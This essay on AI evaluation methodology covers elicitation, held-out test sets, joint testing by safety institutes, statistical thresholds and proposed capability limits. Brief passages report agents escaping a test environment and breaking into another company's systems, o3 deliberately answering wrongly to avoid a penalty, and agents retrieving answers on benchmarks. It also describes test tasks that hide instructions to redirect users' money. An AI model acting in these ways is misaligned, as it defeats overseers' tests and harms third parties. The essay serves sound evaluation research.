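Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until a test shows what a model can do at the level the question requires. A tester might ask the model to break a task into steps, let it run code, or generate several answers and pick the best. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. A tester who skips them could badly underestimate what a dangerous model can do.

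The opposite error is to keep adjusting until the score looks good. To prevent this, the International Network asks evaluators to divide the test items into three non-overlapping sets.

1. An exploratory set of two to five items, which the tester reads closely to see how the model behaves.
2. A tuning set, usually 70 to 80 per cent of the items, for trying out prompts and settings.
3. A final set, usually 20 to 30 per cent, which the tester does not look at while tuning and uses only for the reported score.

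The final set matters because some prompts do well by luck. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving each of 100 items, whatever the prompt, and a tester tries 20 prompts on all 100. The scores will typically fall within about 5 points of 50 per cent, but the highest of the 20 will average about 59 per cent. A tester who reports that score overstates the model's performance by about nine points, because the same prompt would average 50 per cent on items not used to choose it.

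Holding items back leaves fewer for the final score. With 100 items, the final set might contain 25, so a single item would move the score by 4 points. With only 12 items, as in the FrontierMath test above, it would contain about three, which is too few to be useful. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and says that a tester with a very large collection can use a smaller share of it for tuning. Testers should also check where the items came from. If ten flaws come from the same software project and are split between the sets, a prompt that happens to suit that project will look better than it is.

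The guide also requires testers to record which settings they discarded and why. Readers can be more confident in a final prompt that was the second of two than in one that was the best of 200, particularly if the tester didn't hold any items back.

### When several institutes run the same test

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has carried out three joint testing exercises, starting with a pilot in November 2024. Its *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the second, which tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Singapore ran the safety questions in every language, an AI grader marked the answers, and people from each member institute checked the marks in the languages they knew. They found discrepancies in several languages, especially ones such as Telugu and Farsi for which there may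 be less training data. Reviewers also disagreed about answers within a single language, despite detailed marking guides.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which the institutes tested agents on tasks in nine languages involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents and two others as graders. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money elsewhere. An agent failed a trapped task if it refused to do the innocent part, so it couldn't pass by refusing everything. Human reviewers could see the AI graders' verdicts while marking the results, which probably made the reviewers and AI graders agree more often than they would have independently.

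Shared software made the exercises easier. Inspect, which UK AISI created, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, handle the routine parts of an evaluation, such as sending questions to a model, dealing with errors and keeping logs. For the second exercise, the institutes agreed on prompts in advance and used Inspect for the cyber tests, which made the results quicker to review than in the pilot. Evaluators still have to choose the prompt, the budget and the grader, so two institutes using Inspect can run different tests.

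These exercises showed more about grading than about whether institutes can reproduce one another's results, because one institute ran most of the language tests for all of them. Singapore and South Korea have since tried a harder exercise, for which Baek and colleagues wrote 12 office and customer service scenarios, such as scheduling a meeting without revealing to the other company that a lawsuit is under consideration. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every scenario ten times on the same three models, using the same criteria and the same AI grader.

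The results for the six scenarios that Singapore designed show how far the two sets of runs diverged.

| Share of runs | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct, run by Singapore | 38.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Fully correct, run by South Korea | 41.7% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Fully safe, run by Singapore | 51.7% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Fully safe, run by South Korea | 56.7% | 98.3% | 47.5% |

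Of the three models, Model B was correct most often in Singapore's runs and least often in South Korea's. With 60 runs per model, the small gaps between models in South Korea's results could easily be luck, but Model B scored 23 points lower there than in Singapore's runs, which is harder to attribute to luck. The institutes agreed much more closely about safety. Both found Model B by far the safest, although they disagreed about which of the other two was safer.

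Nobody can say for certain what caused the divergence, because the environments differed in several ways at once. In Singapore's version, a simulated user talked to the agent directly, while in South Korea's, the agent had to use a tool to ask the user a question. Singapore stopped an agent after 60 steps and South Korea after 150 messages.

At least one difference visibly affected the scores. On the six scenarios that South Korea designed, 17 of Singapore's 180 runs hit the limit, and the percentages exclude them. Model C was fully correct in 34 of its 52 remaining runs, or 65.4 per cent. If its eight excluded runs count as failures, the figure is 56.7 per cent. South Korea's figure was 50.0 per cent, so the rule for unfinished runs accounts for more than half of the gap.

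### Scores without solutions

Looking up answers can account for a large share of an agent's successes. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, reviewed how Claude Opus 4.8 passed tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents repair real software. In 63 per cent of its successes, the model had looked up the existing repair instead of working one out. When Cursor hid the software's history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent.

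An agent may look up an answer it could have worked out itself. If the 63 per cent applies to the original score, Claude retrieved repairs for about 55 per cent of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points when it couldn't look them up, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks by itself. An employer might prefer an agent that finds an existing repair, so a tester needs to decide beforehand whether searching is part of the skill.

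The tasks may also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

Testers can prevent some shortcuts by cutting off internet access and removing solutions from the test computer. But containment can fail. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems.

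The other defence is to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent did. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common procedure, with examples in a tool called Inspect Scout. A large evaluation produces far more text than people can read, so testers often have another model search the transcripts for signs of cheating. The International Network advises them to check that model's findings against human judgements.

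Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. In one test, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed transcripts from the airline tasks in tau-bench, counting a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led the benchmark to understate the abilities of leading agents by nearly 50 per cent.

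The problems testers find depend partly on which transcripts they read. The International Network suggests paying particular attention to failed and unusual runs, which is a good way to find broken tasks and unfair marking. But someone who reads only failures will mostly find reasons to raise the score. Cursor found its problem by examining successes, so a tester with time to read 50 transcripts should include plenty of successes as well as failures.

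## Uncertainty and thresholds: how a score becomes a yes or a no

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least 60 per cent of a certain class of hacking tasks. An evaluator gives a new model 200 of these tasks, and it solves 124, or 62 per cent. The score is above the threshold, but the model's true success rate across the whole class may be below it, since a different 200 tasks would probably have produced a slightly different score. Somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and whether to require the safeguards when the result is in doubt.

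### How far a score can be out by chance

The standard error is roughly the typical distance between a model's score and the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For a score p on n independent tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). In the example, that is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or 3.4 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 55 to 69 per cent, so the model's true score could plausibly be on either side of the threshold. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error next to every score.

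A much bigger test would help. The evaluator needs about 1,600 tasks to show, with one-sided 95 per cent confidence, that a model scoring 62 per cent has a true accuracy above 60 per cent. But a model whose true accuracy is 62 per cent will score below that about half the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that such a model is above the threshold, the evaluator needs about 3,700 tasks.

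The further a model's true performance is from the threshold, the fewer test cases are needed. *KinyaMed* (2026), which sets accuracy requirements for a medical test, counts a requirement as met only if the lower end of a 95 per cent interval clears it. One requirement is to recognise at least 91 per cent of critical cases. To have a good chance of passing, a system with a true recognition rate of 97 per cent needs 145 cases, while one at 95 per cent needs 365 and one at 93 per cent needs 1,535. An agency that fixes the number of cases in advance therefore also fixes how far from the threshold a model must be for the test to show reliably which side it is on.

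The simple formula works badly for small tests and for scores near 0 or 100 per cent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations with 100 questions in which the formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time. The problem is worst when a model never fails. If it breaks a safety rule in none of 200 trials, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which suggests certainty. But a model that breaks the rule 1.5 per cent of the time has about a one in 20 chance of never breaking it in 200 trials. The paper recommends other intervals, such as Wilson's, that avoid this problem. For a score of 124 out of 200, the choice hardly matters, because Wilson's interval is also about 55 to 68 per cent.

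### Related tasks and unreliable graders

The formula assumes the tasks are independent. If the 200 hacking tasks come from 40 software projects, five from each, a model that solves one of a project's tasks will tend to solve the other four, because all five involve the same code. *GYROval* (2026) gives a standard correction from survey research, which multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of tasks per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If ρ is 0.3, the variance is 2.2 times as large and the standard error rises from 3.4 to 5.1 points. The interval now runs from 52 to 72 per cent, and the 200 tasks provide about as much information as 91 independent ones.

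On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. On another reading test it was only 10 per cent larger than the simple one, so an evaluator needs the data to work out the size of the correction.

Errors in grading are worse in one respect, because running more tasks doesn't reduce them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI grader that accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The expected score is then 0.9 times the true accuracy plus 0.3 times the share of wrong answers. A reported score of 62 per cent therefore corresponds to a true accuracy of (0.62 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 53 per cent. The model that seemed to be above the threshold is probably well below it. The same grader would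 give too low a score to a model whose true accuracy was above 75 per cent.

To make this correction, the evaluator has to estimate how often the grader is wrong by having people mark some of the same answers. This estimate adds uncertainty. In one case that Lee and colleagues calculate, with the same error rates and an unlimited number of test questions, an interval less than 10 points wide still requires about 200 human-marked answers. The method also treats the human marks as correct, which is doubtful for subjects where experts disagree.

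A standard could instead set a minimum level of agreement between graders. Caban proposes a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether a company may release a model. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha corrects for agreement by chance. A minimum would rule out very poor graders, but it isn't enough when a score is near a threshold. If human graders accept 116 of 200 answers and an AI grader accepts those plus ten wrong ones, alpha is about 0.90, which is above the strictest minimum. Yet the score rises from 58 to 63 per cent, enough to cross a threshold of 60 per cent. An evaluator should therefore report which way the grader tends to err as well as how often.

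### These tasks, or all tasks like them

It is also unclear whether the 60 per cent in the law refers to the 200 tasks in the test or to the whole class of tasks they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". Evaluators often report a single figure without saying which they mean, although the two have different uncertainties.

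The difference between the two kinds of accuracy becomes clear when a model attempts each task several times. Some of the variation in scores comes from the choice of tasks, and the rest from the model's inconsistency on the same task. In one of Miller's examples, inconsistency accounts for two-thirds of the variance. If the same is true of the hacking tasks, and the model still averages 62 per cent over ten attempts at each, the two lead to different conclusions.

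| What the evaluator wants to know | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 200 tasks | 0.9 points | 60.3% to 63.7% |
| Accuracy on all tasks of this kind | 2.2 points | 57.7% to 66.3% |

The model is above the threshold on these 200 tasks, but the 2,000 attempts don't show that it is above the threshold on the wider class of similar tasks. Even 100 attempts per task would reduce the standard error for the wider class only to 2.0 points, because the evaluator would still have just 200 tasks. A common mistake is to treat the 2,000 attempts as 2,000 independent tasks, which gives a standard error of 1.1 points, half the correct figure for the wider class.

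A law about dangerous abilities should probably refer to generalized accuracy, since attackers won't confine themselves to the tasks in a benchmark. Benchmark accuracy could be enough for a contract if the buyer and seller have agreed on a fixed acceptance test.

NIST AI 800-3 estimates generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty. Ability minus difficulty gives the log-odds of a right answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of a right answer and the chance of a wrong one. An AI model with an ability of 0.5 has a 62 per cent chance of answering a question of average difficulty, 0, correctly. Its chance falls to 38 per cent on a question of difficulty 1 and rises to 82 per cent on one of difficulty −1. The method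 estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the right and wrong answers.

Keller and colleagues applied a statistical mixed model to results from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, its accuracy estimates were similar to those from a simple average, but with narrower intervals. Some pairs of AI models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a buyer could find that one model is better on the test and still have little reason to expect it to do better elsewhere.

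The difficulty estimates also showed that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, this may mean that different things are difficult for people and AI models, or that the labels were wrong.

An evaluator can also use the method to decide whether to spend money on new questions or on more attempts at the old ones. Models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, one about small tables of data and the other about logical arguments. They were fairly consistent on each table question but did much better on some than others. On the logic task, their results varied more between attempts at the same question and less between questions. Extra attempts would therefore do more to reduce the uncertainty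 in the logic score, while the table score needs more questions.

Mixed models rest on more assumptions than a simple average, for example about how difficulty is distributed across questions. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, but a regulator that relied on the narrower intervals would need staff able to make those checks. Other statistical methods may also reduce the amount of repeated testing needed. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), a different statistical model using only five attempts per task closely tracked the results from 80.

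The three NIST benchmarks are sets of questions. In tests of agents, scores also depend on the scaffold used with the model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 30,000 attempts by agents on 22 benchmarks. It measured reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means that differences between scores reflect only the differences the evaluator wants to measure. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, had a reliability of at least 0.94. Rankings of the underlying models were less reliable, at 0.15 to 0.84, because some models do much better with one scaffold than another. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10.

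A law that applies to models rather than systems therefore needs results from several scaffolds. If the law sets a fixed threshold of 60 per cent, a scaffold that adds 5 points to every model's score could push several models over it, even though their ranking stays the same.

### What a mistake costs

Even a perfectly calculated interval doesn't determine what to do with a model that might be on either side of the line. Laboratories that test physical products have the same problem, and their international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, calls the solution a "decision rule". As *Decision Rule Guidance* (2024) quotes it, this rule describes how a laboratory takes measurement uncertainty into account when it states whether something meets a requirement. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the UK's accreditation body, UKAS, explains that simple acceptance criteria alone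 are not a valid decision rule. Under that guidance, "60 per cent or more" is incomplete because it doesn't specify how to account for uncertainty.

A decision rule has to balance two mistakes. In the hacking example, a miss is leaving a dangerous model without extra safeguards, and a false alarm is imposing them on a model that is under the line. False alarms also do harm, as customers found when they lost Fable 5 for 18 days in June. Let q be the probability that the model is over the line, M the harm from a miss and F the harm from a false alarm. The expected harm is qM from doing nothing and (1 − q)F from acting, so acting does less expected harm when q is greater than F / (F + M). If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), and the institution should act whenever the probability is above 10 per cent.

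Doctors use the same reasoning. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy for prostate cancer if his risk were 20 per cent or more. This threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

Suppose a second model solves 112 of the 200 hacking tasks, or 56 per cent. With a flat prior, which treats every true accuracy as equally likely before the test, the probability that this model is over the line is about 12 per cent, or 13 per cent with the usual normal approximation. Two institutions can agree on the test, the score and the uncertainty and still reach opposite decisions, because they weigh the possible errors differently. An institution that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm has a cut-off of 10 per cent and should impose the safeguards,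 while one that considers them equally bad has a cut-off of 50 per cent and should not.

The same calculation gives the lowest score out of 200 at which institutions with different priorities would act.

| How the institution weighs the two mistakes | Probability above which it acts | Lowest score at which it acts |
|---|---|---|
| A miss is 19 times as bad | 5% | 54.5% |
| A miss is nine times as bad | 10% | 56% |
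| They are equally bad | 50% | 60.5% |
| A false alarm is 19 times as bad | 95% | 66% |

The last row applies if a government must show with 95 per cent confidence that a model is over the line before it can act. This requirement treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss, although it sounds like ordinary scientific caution. The first row applies if the developer must show with the same confidence that its model is under the line. The safeguards will not apply to a model that scores between 54.5 and 65.5 per cent if the government has the burden of proof, but they will if the developer does. For a test this small, the burden of proof matters more than any plausible change to the line.

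More testing can settle some of these disagreements. If the second model took 1,600 tasks and still scored 56 per cent, the probability that it was above the threshold would be less than 0.1 per cent, and neither institution would act. With tests of that length, the institutions would disagree only about models scoring between roughly 58 and 60 per cent. Vickers and colleagues say that a confidence interval can show whether more research is worthwhile. This is their reply to the argument that intervals matter little for decisions, because one should choose the option more likely to turn out best even at odds of 51 to 49. Their reply seems right for AI tests, where another 1,400 tasks may cost far less than either mistake.

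The cost rule treats every miss as equally bad, although a model just over the line is hardly more dangerous than one just under it. The probability also depends on what the institution believed before the test. If it had expected the second model to be at about 62 per cent, give or take 4 points, because the developer's previous model was close to the line, the probability would be about 30 per cent instead of 12. An evaluator can accommodate such differences by reporting the number of tasks, how they are related and how many the model solved, so that each institution can use its own prior and its own judgement of how bad each kind of error would be.

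Underestimating the standard error can also change the decision. A model that scores 54 per cent on 200 independent tasks has about a 4 per cent chance of being over the line, so the more cautious of the two institutions would not act. If the tasks come from 40 projects, as before, the chance is about 12 per cent and that institution should act. When a miss is the worse mistake, an institution should act at a lower score if the test is less precise.

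The safety chapter of the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires developers who sign up to define measurable tiers of risk and add a safety margin before deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for problems such as weak elicitation and safeguards that people might get around. The code gives no figure for the margin, and developers set and justify their own tiers, so one could act at 54.5 per cent and another at 60.5, and both could claim to have allowed for uncertainty.

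The code also excuses a developer from some outside testing if, among other conditions, its new model scores no higher than an older safe one on relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". If the new model is really 5 points more capable and each model is tested on a different set of 200 tasks, the new one still has about a 15 per cent chance of scoring no higher on a given benchmark. Miller recommends giving both models the same tasks and comparing them task by task. This method reduces the chance to about 7 per cent if the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5.

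### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Statistics can turn the judgement that one kind of error is nine times as bad as the other into a cut-off of 56 per cent, but they can't show that the judgement is right. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that such judgements belong to the public and its representatives. They distinguish risk tolerance, which is how much harm a society will put up with, from the risk threshold, which is the level of risk at which somebody must act. They think risk tolerance should be set by democratic deliberation and the threshold should follow from it. They complain that AI companies and safety organisations have set both for themselves, using an arms race with China and speculative dangers to justify lower standards.

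Khlaaf and West's main precedent is nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, held that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, but others had to decide whether to adopt it. Khlaaf and West contrast this with company frameworks that promise to prevent a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining one or giving a number.

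Khlaaf and West are right that developers have a conflict of interest, since a developer bears most of the harm from a false alarm but only part of the harm from a miss. It is less clear how far the precedent extends. Engineers can count how often a shutdown system fails, and the standards Khlaaf and West cite limit that rate. One level allows the system to fail at most 0.1 per cent of the times it is needed. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, far more than the 200 in the example. For a general-purpose model that criminals might misuse, there may be no such rate to measure, because the harm depends on who uses the model and what defences they meet. Khlaaf and West would take that as a reason to test systems for particular uses and not rely on general benchmarks at all. That works for a military system with a defined job, but a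 government deciding whether to allow the release of a general model can't list all its uses in advance.

The usual reply is that technical bodies must still supply comparable measurements, whoever sets the tolerance. A legislature can't sensibly debate how many dangerous models it is willing to miss if every developer measures danger differently. Starr's division of labour supports this reply, because it assigns the measurement of risk to technologists. The two positions are compatible if a legislature decides how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and a technical body works out the corresponding score. The technical body could then revise the score whenever the test improved, without reopening the political question.

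The division is not exact. Somebody has to estimate what a model at 60 per cent would let attackers do, and that estimate mixes evidence with judgement. Technical conventions can also contain political choices. The 95 per cent rule, for example, favours whichever side doesn't have the burden of proof. A standards body can deal with this by publishing the cost ratio that each proposed decision rule implies, so that legislators can see what they would be agreeing to. Congress could debate in public how officials should weigh a miss against a false alarm even when the threshold itself is classified, as it is under Executive Order 14409.

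## Choosing a measure that rival institutions can share

After a government decides how to weigh a miss against a false alarm, it still needs to choose a measure, and a limit that binds rival companies needs one they all accept. Laws in Europe and California use the amount of computation used to train a model. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic replied that a limit also needs tests of the finished model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Another candidate is METR's time horizon, which measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete.

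Developers normally want high scores, but they want low ones when a rule caps the score. A measure that is hard to inflate may still be easy to deflate, and most of these measures come from people trying to track progress rather than restrain it.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used to train a model. A common estimate is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) for each token of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above 10²⁵, the threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. It is well below 10²⁶, the threshold above which California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI safety, applies.

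A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, but the figure leaves out improvements in training methods, which now seem to matter a great deal. On December 4 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. This covers later training as well as the initial stage, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post points out that "most" means the strongest models could still have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOPs.

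McCandlish thinks a threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most rivals'. A lower threshold may not stay useful for long either. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, then in about two years and one month 10²⁵ operations would be enough to achieve what takes 10²⁶ today.

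Developers can also get around a threshold on training compute. They can use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, which then needs less training of its own, so rule-makers have to decide whether to count the large model's compute. They can also train a model less and have it reason for longer when people use it.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest limiting all the compute a company uses to improve its models, not just the compute used in one training run. Companies would then have a reason to relabel this work as something else, so Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful activities as capability research. Their proposal would close some loopholes, but someone would have to inspect what a company's computers were doing.

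### How perplexity works

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the evaluator looks up the probability the model gave to the token that came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages over the whole text. The average is the model's loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

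perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one.

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, 1.39, is the loss, which corresponds to a perplexity of 4, the same as for a choice between four equally likely tokens.

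If two models use different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), their raw figures are not comparable, even on the same text.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 2.0 nats | 2.4 nats |
| Average length of a token | 4 bytes | 5 bytes |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Model B predicts a million bytes of text better than Model A, with a total loss of 480,000 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) compared with 500,000. Model A still has a much better perplexity, because perplexity is based on the average loss per token, and Model A makes 250,000 predictions while Model B makes 200,000 harder ones. Dividing the loss per token by ln 2 and by the bytes per token gives bits per byte, which puts both models on the same scale.

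Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, according to Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Under a limit on raw perplexity, Anthropic's models would look closer to it than equally good ones from OpenAI.

Bits per byte makes losses comparable across tokenizers, but not across different texts. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code. One company's code may be more repetitive, and so easier to predict. Each company's model has also probably trained on other code by the same engineers, which would make the test code easier for it to predict than for a competitor's model.

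### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures for models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The drop in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 corresponds to a drop in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1.

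Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would agree on a first limit and commit not to cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a comment on that piece, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since the proposal asks companies to stop at an agreed point, though they have not yet agreed on one.

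The best argument for perplexity is that nobody has to guess in advance which abilities to test. A benchmark can only measure abilities that somebody has thought of, and Pachocki admits he does not know which will come next. Perplexity can also be measured before the later stages of training, so a developer could stop early. Unlike compute, it also reflects improvements in training methods.

The drawback is that a loss of 0.70 has no obvious meaning for anyone outside a laboratory. A legislature that wanted to prevent a certain amount of harm couldn't work out which loss corresponded to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the remark but still thinks perplexity is highly useful.

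The timing of a limit is also very uncertain. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent pace, but almost three years at the earlier one. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI has only a small amount of held-out data and that the curve may not account for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

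### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for good results. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) describes.

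| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

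Kaplan is right that loss can't measure what a finished model can do, but a supporter of OpenAI's proposal could reasonably reply that GPT-4.5 might have scored higher than o3 if OpenAI had given it as much reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would restrict the quality of the model that developers start from, and therefore probably how far later training could take it. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's own summary that a model's loss suggests the least it can do but not the most.

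Another drawback is that developers can shift the figure by changing how they set up training or format the test. For example, a developer could leave most of the code out of the initial stage of training and add it after somebody had measured the loss. The model would seem bad at predicting code and then quickly become good at it.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on the initial stage would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards can learn to obtain them in ways its developer didn't intend. According to Anthropic's reply, as reported in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), companies could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods. They would then progress faster once the limit rose.

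Kaplan would combine a capability score for the finished model with tests of whether it can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is closer to OpenAI's position than it looks, because Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". If a developer had to stop when its model's loss fell below 0.89 or its index score rose above 145, GPT-4.5 would fail on loss and o3 on the index, while GPT-4o and o1 would pass. A developer could evade this rule only by keeping both its measured loss high and its index score low. However, the rule would also stop more models that posed no danger than a limit on either measure alone.

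The larger gap is over who does the measuring. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, while Kaplan suggests independent testers and evaluators who work inside the companies. Anthropic says it has talked to OpenAI about the pace of development (财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026)). Pachocki still called for "a stopping point" in an interview published on December 7.

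Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a limit that depends less on the exact score. Companies would wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. They would still have to agree which models advance the frontier, but they would not need to know what a particular loss meant.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Like NIST's analysis, it uses item response theory, which is based on ability minus difficulty, but it assigns a difficulty to each benchmark rather than to each question. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that this allows comparisons between models that have never taken the same test.

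Suppose one model scores 73 per cent on an easy benchmark and 50 per cent on a hard one. The log-odds of those scores are 1 and 0, so the hard benchmark is one unit more difficult. A second model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73 per cent, so its ability is one unit higher than the first model's. It should score about 88 per cent on the easy benchmark. Epoch AI's method also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, which this example leaves out.

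The index can outlast any single benchmark. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent on MMLU in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so little room was left for improvement. The index's maintainers can add harder benchmarks, as long as some models are tested on both the old and the new ones.

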